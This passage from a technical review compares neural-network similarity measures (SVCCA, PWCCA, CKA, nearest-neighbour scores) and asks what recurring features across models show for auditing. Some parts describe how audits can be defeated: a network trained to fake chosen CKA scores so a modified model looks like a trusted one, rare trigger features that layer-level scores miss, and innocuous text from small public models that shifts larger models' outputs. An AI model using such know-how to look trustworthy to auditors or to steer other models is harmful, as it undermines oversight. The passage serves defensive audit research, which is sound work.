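SVCCA also provided early evidence that shared directions matter to the output. Raghu and colleagues compared two networks trained from different seeds, took the top directions that SVCCA found for a layer of 512 neurons, and projected the layer's activations onto them. With 25 directions and no retraining, the network was nearly as accurate as with the full layer. Matching that accuracy with random neurons, or with the most active ones, took far more than 25. Each useful direction was also spread over several neurons, since keeping the 100 most relevant neurons gave lower accuracy than keeping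 20 directions. However, the experiment lacked an important control, a comparison with an equal number of principal components from a single network. The shared directions may have worked well because they carried much of the variance, in which case an auditor could find equally useful ones without a second network.

### Weighting the directions

A plain average treats every canonical direction as equally important, even though some may be noise. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, compared a layer during training with its final state and found many correlations still changing well after the network's performance had levelled off. They then compared an early checkpoint with one from halfway through training to find the 100 most stable and 100 least stable directions. The stable ones remained stable for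 the rest of training, while the others quickly lost their correlation with the original. They interpret the first group as signal and the second as noise that the network does not need.

Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) replaces the average with

$$\text{PWCCA} = \sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\sum_j |\langle \mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{z}_j\rangle|}{\sum_l \sum_j |\langle \mathbf{h}_l, \mathbf{z}_j\rangle|},$$

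where $\mathbf{z}_j$ is the list of neuron *j*'s activations and $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the list for canonical direction *i*, scaled to length 1. A direction that accounts for more of the layer's activity gets more weight. The weights come from only one of the two layers, so swapping the layers can change the score. In a test on artificial data with a known mix of shared signal and unshared noise, the plain average underestimated the shared part as the noise dimensions multiplied, and PWCCA was largely unaffected.

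Morcos and colleagues then asked whether networks that generalise are more alike than networks that memorise. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five on the same images with labels shuffled at random. The memorising networks all had the same shuffled labels, so they faced an identical task, but they could learn it only by storing individual images. Both groups reached almost zero training error. The generalising networks were as similar to one another as the memorising networks were in the early layers, but much more similar in later layers. A memorising network was no more similar to another memorising network than to a generalising one. Only the generalising networks gave similar outputs on test images.

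This is some of the best layer-level evidence that recurrence is a sign of general structure. It also suggests that ranking features by recurrence would push memorised content down the list, because the directions involved in memorising a private document or a rare trigger phrase may well differ between training runs.

Even the generalising networks were far from identical in their later layers. Wider networks were more alike, and across pairs of networks of different widths, the correlation between PWCCA distance and test accuracy was −0.96. When 200 networks of identical design were trained with various learning rates (the size of each training update), they fell into five clusters that corresponded to the learning rate. Grouping the networks by how well they tolerated ablation produced the same clusters. Agreement among runs with one learning rate may therefore be weak evidence about runs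 with another.

### Centred kernel alignment

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) object to measures that, like CCA, ignore all invertible linear transformations. Part of their objection concerns sample size. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons with linearly independent activations, and researchers record only 1,000 inputs. Weighted sums of the neurons can produce any list of 1,000 numbers, so the layer's subspace is the entire space. The same is true of every other such layer, so CCA cannot tell them apart. SVCCA avoids this problem only if its first step removes enough directions.

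They also argue that scale is informative. Networks trained from different seeds have similar large principal components, and so place similar pairs of images at similar distances. Kapoor and colleagues later found that rotation is almost enough to align two networks, which supports this argument because rotations preserve distances.

Their alternative, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two networks relate the inputs to one another. For each network, the matrix $XX^\top$ records how similar the activation vectors are for every pair of inputs. CKA measures how well the two networks' matrices agree, and in its usual linear form it reduces to

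$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite this as

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i^X \lambda_j^Y \langle \mathbf{u}_i^X, \mathbf{u}_j^Y\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_i^X)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_j^Y)^2}}.$$

Each $\lambda$ is proportional to the variance along a principal component, and $\mathbf{u}$ is the list of activations along that component, scaled to length 1. Without the $\lambda$ terms, the formula would be much the same as averaging squared canonical correlations. CKA is therefore a form of CCA that weights directions by their variance.

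Like CCA, CKA gives the rotation example a perfect score of 1. The two measures differ if network B represents $x_2$ at a tenth of its original strength, so that the variances in B are 1 and 0.01. Both canonical correlations are still 1, but CKA falls to $1.01/\sqrt{2 \times 1.0001}$, or about 0.71.

To test the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks from different seeds. For each layer in one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another was the one at the same depth. It was 99.3% of the time with CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, 11.1% with PWCCA, and 9.9% and 15.1% with two versions of SVCCA. With only nine or ten layers, guessing would do about as well as the CCA methods. The gap was much smaller for transformers, where every measure did reasonably well. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) still applies a variant of SVCCA to language models.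 However, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes CKA as having largely replaced SVCCA for comparing networks with independent starting weights.

Kornblith and colleagues also found that two networks mostly shared the directions with the largest variance, and that they shared far fewer directions than the layer had neurons. Just before the output of the CIFAR-10 networks, the shared subspace had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

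### Objections to CKA

Weighting by variance has costs of its own. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove that CKA can collapse when some points move and the rest stay still. Take a layer's activations and make a copy in which a share $r \le 1/2$ of the points stay where they are, while the others all move a distance *c* in the same direction. As *c* grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

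$$\frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{\|\text{mean of the unmoved points}\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|\mathbf{x}\|^2 \text{ over all points}}\cdot\sqrt{d},$$

where *d* is an estimate of the layer's effective number of dimensions. Because CKA subtracts the mean, moving all points but one has the same effect as moving that one point the opposite way. With 10,000 points, a single outlier gives $r = 0.0001$. If the middle factor is 1 and *d* is 25, the limit is about 0.0005, although 9,999 of the points have not moved relative to one another.

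Davari and colleagues found similar effects in a trained CIFAR-10 classifier. In the last layer before the output, they shifted the activations for one class of images in a direction that kept the classes separated. CKA between the original and shifted activations dropped to nearly 0, yet the same linear classifier still sorted both sets with over 90% accuracy. High CKA scores can also mislead. The early layers of a generalising network, a memorising network and an untrained one all had fairly high CKA with one another, even though their filters looked completely different and were not equally useful.

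Davari and colleagues also trained a network to produce whatever pattern of CKA scores they chose. They could raise or lower the similarity between all its layers while its accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.4%, and they even made the grid of scores form pictures of a carrot and a Christmas tree. A developer could presumably do something similar to make a modified model score as similar to a trusted one. Davari and colleagues urge particular caution when a model's training is unknown, as it often is to an outside auditor. They advise using CKA alongside other measures and stating what kind of similarity each one captures.

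For audits, insensitivity to small directions is probably a worse fault than sensitivity to outliers. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, starting with the smallest. After each deletion they trained a linear classifier on what remained and measured how well it told positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a change as detectable by a given measure once the damaged layer's distance from the original exceeded the distance between the original and the same layer in a network trained from another seed. They also tested the orthogonal Procrustes distance, the distance that remains between two layers after the best possible rotation.

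| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier accuracy by then (80% at the start, 50% is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

PWCCA detected the damage earliest, but differences between seeds affected it more than differences in depth. It rated the seventh layers of two BERT models as further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network. Ding and colleagues found the Procrustes distance a good compromise. CKA's insensitivity follows from its formula. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that the effect of disturbing one principal component depends on the square of its variance, so a component with a tenth of the variance has about a hundredth of the influence.

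### From layer scores to feature scores

A layer-level score can help an auditor answer coarse questions, such as which layer of a reference model to compare with layer 20 of the target, or which layers fine-tuning has changed most. But even for these questions, the choice of measure affects the result. *Erased, but Not Gone* compares models trained to forget part of their data with a retrained reference model. It finds that the "unlearned" models look closer to the reference under SVCCA than under CKA, so an auditor who used only SVCCA would judge the forgetting more successful than one who used CKA.

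To rank features, an auditor needs a score for each one. CCA gives a correlation for each direction it returns, but those directions can be arbitrary. In the rotation example, both correlations are 1, so CCA could equally well return $x_1$ and $x_2$ or any rotated pair of axes, and nothing in the calculation identifies $x_1$ as a feature.

A better approach is to start with a feature found by some other method, such as a neuron or a dictionary feature, and ask how well the other network's layer predicts it. Suppose the feature's activation is a weighted sum of the neurons in network A's layer, and let $c_i$ be its correlation with A's *i*-th canonical direction. If these directions span the whole layer, the highest correlation *R* that any direction in network B can have with the feature satisfies

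$$R^2 = \sum_i c_i^2\,\rho_i^2, \qquad \sum_i c_i^2 = 1.$$

This is the single-feature case of a formula that Kornblith and colleagues give for regression between whole layers. If a feature has a correlation of 0.8 with a direction whose canonical correlation is 0.95, and 0.6 with one whose canonical correlation is 0.10, then $R^2$ is $0.64 \times 0.9025 + 0.36 \times 0.01$, or 0.58, and *R* is 0.76. Any direction in A with no counterpart in B has a canonical correlation $\rho_i$ of 0. In 2017, Raghu and colleagues used a similar calculation to measure how strongly each layer of an image classifier correlated with the score for a single class. The network became sensitive to fire engines at an earlier layer than to particular breeds of dog.

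Scores for single features can reveal differences that are lost in an average. Suppose networks A and B share 100 uncorrelated directions, each with variance 1. A also has a trigger feature, uncorrelated with the rest, whose activation is 10 on one token in 10,000 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is about 0.01. When the trigger appears, this feature contributes as much to the length of the activation vector as the other 100 directions typically do together. Yet CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA all give the two layers a score of exactly 1, because B has only 100 directions and A matches them all. CKA is 0.9999995, although the trigger feature's own *R* is 0.

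To find that 0, an auditor needs a candidate feature to test and input that activates it, and may not have either. Many directions in a real network have low canonical correlations, most of them perhaps noise of the kind that Morcos and colleagues described, so a list of poorly matched directions would be long. A random sample of 5,000 tokens also has about a 61% chance of containing no trigger, in which case the feature would have no variance to measure. Kapoor and colleagues found that the deeper layers of image classifiers agreed much less on unusual images, such as stylised versions of photographs, than on ordinary ones, while the early layers agreed about equally on both. Scores from ordinary data therefore probably overstate how far networks agree on the odd inputs that auditors care about.

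A high *R* can also mislead. With many neurons and few inputs, a linear fit can look good by chance, so the score needs a correction or a test on fresh data. Even a genuine fit shows only that B's layer contains enough information to reconstruct the feature, and B may not use that information. This is clearest in early layers. Kapoor and colleagues note that these layers are close to linear functions of the input even before training, so one network can predict another's early features well when neither has learned anything.

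## What agreement between networks is evidence of

Two untrained networks can agree on a feature just because they process the same text, so agreement alone does not show that the task requires the feature. Trained networks can also match by chance when many features are compared. They may agree because they learned from the same documents, because one learned from the other's outputs, or because they share a mistake.

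Bayes' rule gives the weight that a match deserves. Let *T* be the hypothesis that the task demands the feature, so that most networks trained on it will develop it, and let *A* be the hypothesis that the feature is an artifact of some kind. Then

$$\frac{P(T \mid \text{match})}{P(A \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(T)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(\text{match} \mid T)}{P(\text{match} \mid A)}.$$

Chance, shared data, shared ancestry and shared error all make a match more likely under *A*, and so make it weaker evidence for *T*.

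### Chance and the Platonic hypothesis

The main dispute about chance agreement is over *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola. They propose that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture, training objective or type of data. If so, a recurring feature would probably reflect something in the world, which would be a strong reason to audit it first.

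Their best-known evidence compares image models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they find the ten other pictures whose activations lie closest to it in the image model. They do the same with the captions in the language model, and count how many of the ten neighbours coincide. The mutual nearest-neighbour score averages this overlap over all *n* samples:

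$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k},$$

where $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the *k* nearest neighbours of sample *i* in model A. Huh and colleagues took the score of the best-matching pair of layers and found that it rose with the language model's ability.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that similarity scores can rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. One reason is width. Suppose two layers contain independent noise, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. In a finite sample of size $n$, the covariances between them are not exactly zero, and their squares add up to $d_X d_Y/(n-1)$ on average, where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the widths of the layers. If both layers have width $d$, their expected CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 samples, that is 0.11 for 128 dimensions, 0.50 for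 1,024 and 0.80 for 4,096. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so their baseline is lower, but it is still higher for wide models than for narrow ones. The nearest-neighbour score, which compares the $k$ nearest neighbours of each sample, has a chance level of $k/(n-1)$ at any width, here about 0.01.

Depth also inflates scores, because deeper models have more pairs of layers to choose from. Two 24-layer models have 576 pairs between them. If each unrelated pair had a 1% chance of passing some threshold, independently of the others, at least one would pass 99.7% of the time. Neighbouring layers resemble one another, so the true figure is lower, but it still grows with depth. Gurnee and colleagues subtracted their rotated baseline for the same reason.

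Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by permutation. They shuffle the captions so that each picture has the wrong one, apply the same shuffle to every layer of the language model, and repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of the best pair of layers. Doing this many times (200 in their simulations) shows what scores the procedure produces when there is no relation to find. They take the 95th percentile of these scores, together with the observed one, as a threshold $\tau$ and compute

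$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

An observed score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models. It lowered CKA's correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the Procrustes distance's from 0.89 to 0.39. SVCCA also lost its trend, but the nearest-neighbour score kept a correlation of about 0.85. The researchers conclude that models increasingly agree on which samples are close to one another, but not on the distances between them or on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

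Shuffling tests only whether two models are related at all. Two untrained networks could pass this test because both respond to the same inputs. A calibrated score therefore rules out chance, but not the other explanations for a match.

### Replies to the calibrated result

Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. With only 1,024 samples, two models may choose the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the pool to 15 million, and the score for ten neighbours between image and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a captioned photograph of a car, an image model may pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Agreement between two models of the same type of data stayed stable as the pool grew. Agreement between image and language models was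 also stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the pool, which suggests that these models share broad categories but arrange the contents differently.

In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, You, Jang and colleagues built a global measure that ignores exact distances. It compares the models' minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect all the samples with the least total length. After calibration, the share of links that the trees had in common still rose with model ability. When they also required the lengths of shared links to agree, the trend weakened at both the local and global scales.

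How much it weakened depends on how strict the requirement is. Each shared link gets the weight $\exp(-|\ln D_X - \ln D_Y|/\tau)$, where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are its rescaled lengths in the two models and $\tau$ now sets the tolerance. A link that is 10% longer in one model keeps 91% of its weight at a tolerance of 1, but less than 0.01% at a tolerance of 0.01. Few pairs of independently trained models could meet the stricter requirement, so failing to meet it is only weak evidence about whether they are converging.

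Shi, Han and colleagues argue in *From Plato to Aristotle*, an October 2026 reply, that calibration itself can remove a real trend. They point out that the layers with the highest chance-level CKA need not be the layers that match best. Chance-level CKA grows with a layer's effective number of dimensions, so one high-dimensional pair of layers can set the threshold for the whole comparison. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, while a larger model has a best score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.45. Calibration turns the rise from 0.50 to 0.60 into a fall from 0.38 to 0.27.

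Similarly, in the LLaMA-1 language models, calibration turned a rising trend in CKA with model size (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through the language models or at the end, the trend kept its sign after calibration. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. They also find that about 88% of the links shared by two spanning trees join a sample to its nearest neighbour, so the global measure of You and colleagues mostly repeats the local one. They attribute at least part of the collapse that Koepke and colleagues saw to a change of scale, because a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances in a larger pool.

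*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) traces the disagreement to the original hypothesis, which does not specify what transformations leave a representation "the same". Allowing any linear map almost guarantees agreement on a small sample, but requiring distances to match exactly means that models of different widths can hardly ever agree.

None of this work measures whether single features recur in different models. Two models could agree on every nearest neighbour, and describing each model could still require different features. The method does carry over to audits, though. An auditor who searches several layers and thousands of units for the best match should run the same search on shuffled data before counting that match as a recurrence.

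### Controls with random networks

To find out whether training produced a feature, researchers need to compare trained networks with untrained ones. In a 2009 study that makes the case for such controls, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after that study, lists many interpretability methods that likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

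Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 sampled features per SAE. It then saw passages with some words marked and judged, from the explanation, whether those words were the ones that activated the feature.

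In the largest model, the explanations scored about as well for the randomised copies as for the trained network, but in the smallest models they scored higher for the trained network. The scores were near chance only in a control where every occurrence of a word received a fresh random vector, so that the input had no consistent structure. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is already sparse, since any given word is rare, and that random layers preserve or even increase this sparsity.

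The features themselves did differ, although the usual scores did not reflect this. In the randomised networks, features tended to respond to one token or a handful of tokens at every depth. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected of more abstract features.

Heap and colleagues did not test whether the features of random networks recur across networks. Some probably would, because a feature that responds to a single token depends more on the token than on the weights, and any network that distinguishes tokens could contain it. The single-word neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found may be of this kind, since their rotated baseline does not test whether a feature required training.

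A direct control would be to match features between untrained networks using the same procedure and count how many recur. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends milder controls, such as randomising one block of layers or using a partly trained network. If a feature still appears when everything except the word embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the input) is random, it was probably already in the embeddings.

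Such a test is easy to pass. The paper raises the more serious concern that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. Recurrence does not solve this, because a wrong explanation of a feature may fit the feature's matches in other networks as well as it fits the original.

### Shared data and shared ancestry

Networks that train on the same data become more alike. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small image and language models whose training sets shared anywhere from none to all of their examples. The models' representational similarity, measured by CKA, generally rose with the overlap, even on types of data that neither model had seen.

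They also varied the task while holding the data constant. Both models in a pair saw identical images that combined a shape, a digit and a colour, but one might learn to classify the shape and the other the digit. The more attributes the two tasks shared, the more similar the models became. So part of the agreement between networks comes from the task, as the proposal to rank features by recurrence requires. However, all the models were small, and both models in a pair always had the same architecture.

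Training data also affects which features can recur. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) compared language models with text-embedding models and found that they agreed more about frequent words than rare ones. The pattern fits a noise level proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have ten times the noise. The paper also found that SAE features often agree better across models than raw activations do, which suggests that networks can represent the same attributes even if they combine them differently. But if frequency affects single features in the same way, ranking them by recurrence will favour common subjects. A feature for a rare subject may then look model-specific only because each network saw too few examples to represent it accurately.

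Shared data matters most when an auditor counts recurrences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature the task requires appears in another network with probability 0.8, that an artifact does so with probability 0.1, and that the auditor starts with even odds between the two. One recurrence multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.1 = 8, which raises the probability that the task requires the feature to 8/9, or about 0.89. Five independent recurrences multiply the odds by $8^5$, or 32,768, which raises that probability to about 0.99997.

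If the five recurrences have one common cause, they stand or fall together. Once the feature has appeared in one of the networks, it is certain to appear in the other four, whether it is real or an artifact, so those four add nothing. The odds rise by a factor of 8, and the probability stays at 0.89. What matters is the number of independent sources behind the networks:

| Independent sources | Factor by which the odds rise | Probability that the feature is real |
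|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.889 |
| 2 | 64 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 512 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 0.99997 |

Even a small chance of a common cause greatly weakens the evidence from agreement. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an artifact comes from a source that all five networks learned from, in which case all five develop it. Otherwise, it recurs independently as before. Its probability of appearing in all five is then about 0.02 instead of 0.00001. For a real feature, the probability is $0.8^5$, or 0.33, so five recurrences multiply the odds that a feature is real by about 16. Adding networks does not help. With ten recurrences out of ten, the factor falls to about 5, because a real feature would probably have been missed at least once, while an artifact from a common source would appear in all ten.

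Whether a feature's recurrences across networks are independent depends on the kind of artifact that might have caused it. Five networks trained from different random seeds on the same text count as five independent samples when the possible cause is an accident of the starting weights. They count as only one when it is a quirk of the text, such as a legal notice that appears on millions of web pages, because all five networks learned from it.

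Models from different developers can still share training data, which limits the benefit of comparing them. Li, Vu and colleagues note that GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi models were all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. A feature that recurs in all four may reflect how the archive's operators collect pages or what people tend to post online.

Models are more closely dependent when they share ancestry. They may be fine-tuned from the same base model, but separately initialised models can also be related through distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. If three of five models learned from the outputs of a fourth, those four count as one source for anything passed on through the outputs. Five recurrences then multiply the odds by 64 at most, and by less if the fifth model trained on the same web pages. An auditor who doesn't know how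 the reference models are related cannot tell which row of the table applies. The recurrence of an inherited feature is not evidence that the task requires it, but the feature may still matter, since a harmful tendency does as much damage in the student as in the teacher.

### Shared errors

Networks may also agree on something no auditor would want them to learn. Because of superposition, the directions of unrelated features often overlap. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.4, adding ten units of one feature also adds four units along the other's direction. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025; presented at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference) reports that some of these overlaps recur across networks instead of differing by chance.

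Gong and colleagues took published SAEs for two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small, and looked for pairs of features with similar directions but unrelated labels. Strengthening one feature in a pair tended to raise the probability of words associated with the other. In one test, they gave a model the prompt "After trying the new recipe, my brother absolutely" and pushed its activations along a "Beethoven" direction, which overlaps with a feature for frustration and suffering.

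They then tested whether overlaps found in both small models would predict how to influence larger ones. For each type of target word, they collected text snippets that strongly activate the overlapping features and put them in front of prompts for three larger models. An attempt counted as a success if it moved words of the target type into the model's 30 most likely next tokens.

| Target words | Larger model | Success with overlapping text | Success with random text |
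|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 18.2% |
| Locations | Gemma 2 9B | 12.7% | 10.7% |
| Locations | Llama 3.1 70B | 28.2% | 24.5% |
| Numbers | Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 30.6% |
| Numbers | Gemma 2 9B | 29.9% | 27.2% |
| Numbers | Llama 3.1 70B | 8.9% | 7.1% |
| Science | Llama 3.1 8B | 20.1% | 17.9% |
| Science | Gemma 2 9B | 20.4% | 20.2% |
| Science | Llama 3.1 70B | 48.2% | 42.2% |

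These differences are small, at most six percentage points, though all but one (science words in Gemma) are statistically significant. For number words in the two smaller of these models, text from weakly overlapping features worked slightly better than text from strongly overlapping ones, so the degree of overlap does not always predict the effect. Several other types of target showed no clear transfer. A stronger method adds vectors computed from the same snippets to the larger model's activations. It succeeded more than 95% of the time for locations, names and emotions, but it requires access to the model's internals, and Gong and colleagues tuned its strength to get this result.

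Some of these overlaps may reflect real associations rather than errors. Gong and colleagues asked two language models to look for a hidden connection in each of 459,229 overlapping pairs. At least one model found a plausible connection in 27.7% of them, but most still have no obvious explanation. In a separate test, a model compared a strongly overlapping pair with a weakly overlapping pair whose labels were equally dissimilar, and judged the strongly overlapping pair more closely related 64.3% of the time. Texts about Beethoven often mention his deafness and suffering, so the networks may have learned a real association from similar web text.

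A feature that recurs across networks may be a weakness they share. An attacker could study a small public model to find innocuous text that shifts the output of a larger one, without seeing inside the larger model. An auditor who marks a feature as harmless because it is labelled "Beethoven" and appears in several networks would miss this. Recurrence makes the weakness more serious, because one attack could work on many models.

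Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem to identify a more general limit on what agreement can show. If an internal state responds to dogs, and also to horses in poor light, it might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dog or badly lit horse" and always be right. The state's correlations with the input are consistent with both readings, and finding the same responses in a second network doesn't rule out either one. Landau and Keren argue that what the state represents depends on what the rest of the system does with it, so researchers have to study how the network uses a feature as well as what activates it.

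## Recurring neurons and attention heads: persistence in training and effect of removal

Two groups compared networks trained from different seeds and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Nandan and colleagues ablated neurons and found that recurring neurons matter more to the output than others do. Bali and colleagues ablated attention heads and found that in deeper layers, the heads that recur least tend to matter more. Neither group used dictionaries, so both results concern retrained networks.

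### Recurring neurons during training

Nandan and colleagues studied five copies of GPT-2 Small after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps (a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training). They computed Gurnee and colleagues' excess correlation on 5 million tokens, but judged each pair of networks separately instead of averaging over four. A neuron can therefore count as recurring relative to one network but not another, so this test is looser than requiring a match in most of the other networks.

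| Training steps | Recurring at a threshold of 0.4 | Recurring at 0.5 | Recurring at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At every threshold, the share of recurring neurons rose quickly at first and then barely at all. At a threshold of 0.5, the share at the first checkpoint was already 83% of the share at the last. Most of the growth must have happened in the first quarter of training, before the study's first measurement.

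Nandan and colleagues measured persistence and found that more than 80% of the neurons that were recurring at one checkpoint were still recurring at a later one. The share was above 90% in the last two of the twelve layers and lowest between about the third and sixth.

This measure tracks a neuron's label rather than its behaviour, so a neuron whose excess correlation slips from 0.51 to 0.49 loses the label although it has hardly changed. Non-recurring neurons keep their label even more reliably. Suppose exactly 80% of the neurons recurring at 100,000 steps were still recurring at 200,000. They would make up 3.8% of all neurons, and newcomers would make up the other 1.8% needed to reach 5.56%. Those newcomers would be fewer than 2% of the neurons that were not recurring at 100,000 steps, so over 98% of that group would have kept its label. The newcomers would also be nearly a third of the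 neurons recurring at 200,000 steps.

A fair comparison would correlate each neuron's activations with those of the same neuron at a later checkpoint, and check whether recurring neurons change less than others. This doesn't require matching neurons, because each neuron keeps its place in the layer during training. Nandan and colleagues did not make this comparison, so they have not shown that recurring features persist better than model-specific ones. Their checkpoints also come from a single stage of training, whereas an auditor's notes must stay accurate after fine-tuning.

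A description of the algorithm a model uses may stay accurate for longer than a record of which components carry it out. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* follows circuits through 300 billion tokens of training, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Other attention heads sometimes replaced the original ones, but the circuit's overall algorithm stayed the same. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott describes the underlying difficulty as one of circuit identity, meaning that it is unclear what should count as the same circuit in another model. For example, attention heads, feed-forward layers or some combination of parts could all keep track of which adjectives belong to which noun.

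### The control group in the neuron ablations

To test importance, Nandan and colleagues set the outputs of all the recurring neurons to zero at once. This substantially changed the model's predictions, as measured by both loss and Kullback–Leibler divergence. They report that ablating "all non-universal neurons" produced minimal change at every checkpoint and in every model. The pattern was the same with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6.

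The result for the control group is surprising, because zeroing those neurons ought to remove much of what the model computes. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, of which about 2,100 were recurring at the last checkpoint, so the control group would contain some 34,800, or 94%. Each feed-forward layer also has about twice as many weights as the attention layer beside it.

If the description is literally correct, 6% of the neurons do nearly all the useful computation in the feed-forward layers. The difference in group size would then strengthen the finding, because removing the group that was 16 times larger had the smaller effect. But the control may have been only a sample of the other neurons, perhaps as large as the recurring set. Nandan and colleagues describe no sampling and give no group sizes for the ablations. If the groups were equal in size, the result would be much less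 surprising and would show only that recurring neurons matter more on average than the others. The models are public, so one more ablation run could settle the question.

On either reading, the control group includes every neuron below the threshold, even one with an excess correlation of 0.49, so it is not a set of model-specific neurons. About 5.6% of all neurons lie between 0.4 and 0.5 at the last checkpoint, nearly as many as lie above 0.5. The experiment therefore compares very good matches with a mixture of moderate and poor ones.

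Recurring neurons also had the larger effect when Nandan and colleagues ablated each layer separately, so differences between layers probably do not explain the result. However, the effect was far larger in the first layer than in any other, so that layer may account for much of the total. Many recurring neurons in the earliest layers respond to single words, and a model that cannot process its input properly will do badly at everything else.

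The researchers do not report matching neurons on activation frequency, but frequency alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Gurnee and colleagues found that recurring neurons are active less often than others in the same layer, which should make their average effect smaller. Weight size is a more plausible explanation, because recurring neurons typically have larger weights than their neighbours, and zeroing a neuron removes its activation multiplied by its output weights. If weight size does explain the gap, an auditor can measure it in a single network.

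Some of the effect may also come from neurons that regulate attention heads or the model's confidence. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads often turn off by attending to the marker at the start of a text. In GPT-2 medium, the median head copies 19.4 times less from this marker than from an average token. Many recurring neurons respond to the marker, and zeroing them might disturb heads throughout the text. Another neuron, in the last layer, has large weights but hardly favours any token over another. When Gurnee and colleagues raised its activation, the model's predictions became less confident, but the correct next token's rank mostly stayed the same. Ablating a neuron like this could change the Kullback–Leibler divergence considerably without removing any knowledge.

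GPT-2 Small is also unusual. Gurnee and colleagues found that it had more than three times as large a share of recurring neurons as GPT-2 Medium, and more neurons with similar weights. Ablation effects can also differ between the two models. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), zeroing neurons associated with a sentence's agent (the person or thing that performs the action) reduced performance by 9.4% in GPT-2 Small but only 0.8% in GPT-2 Medium. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) also uses random neurons as a control, drawn with five different seeds. A similar control, with the group size stated, would make the result of Nandan and colleagues much easier to interpret.

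### Neurons that are easy to describe

Recurring neurons appeal to researchers partly because many have a clear description, such as "responds to words in medical abstracts". Research on image classifiers gives reason to doubt that such neurons are especially important. In a separate study from the work on PWCCA, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each unit was for one class of images:

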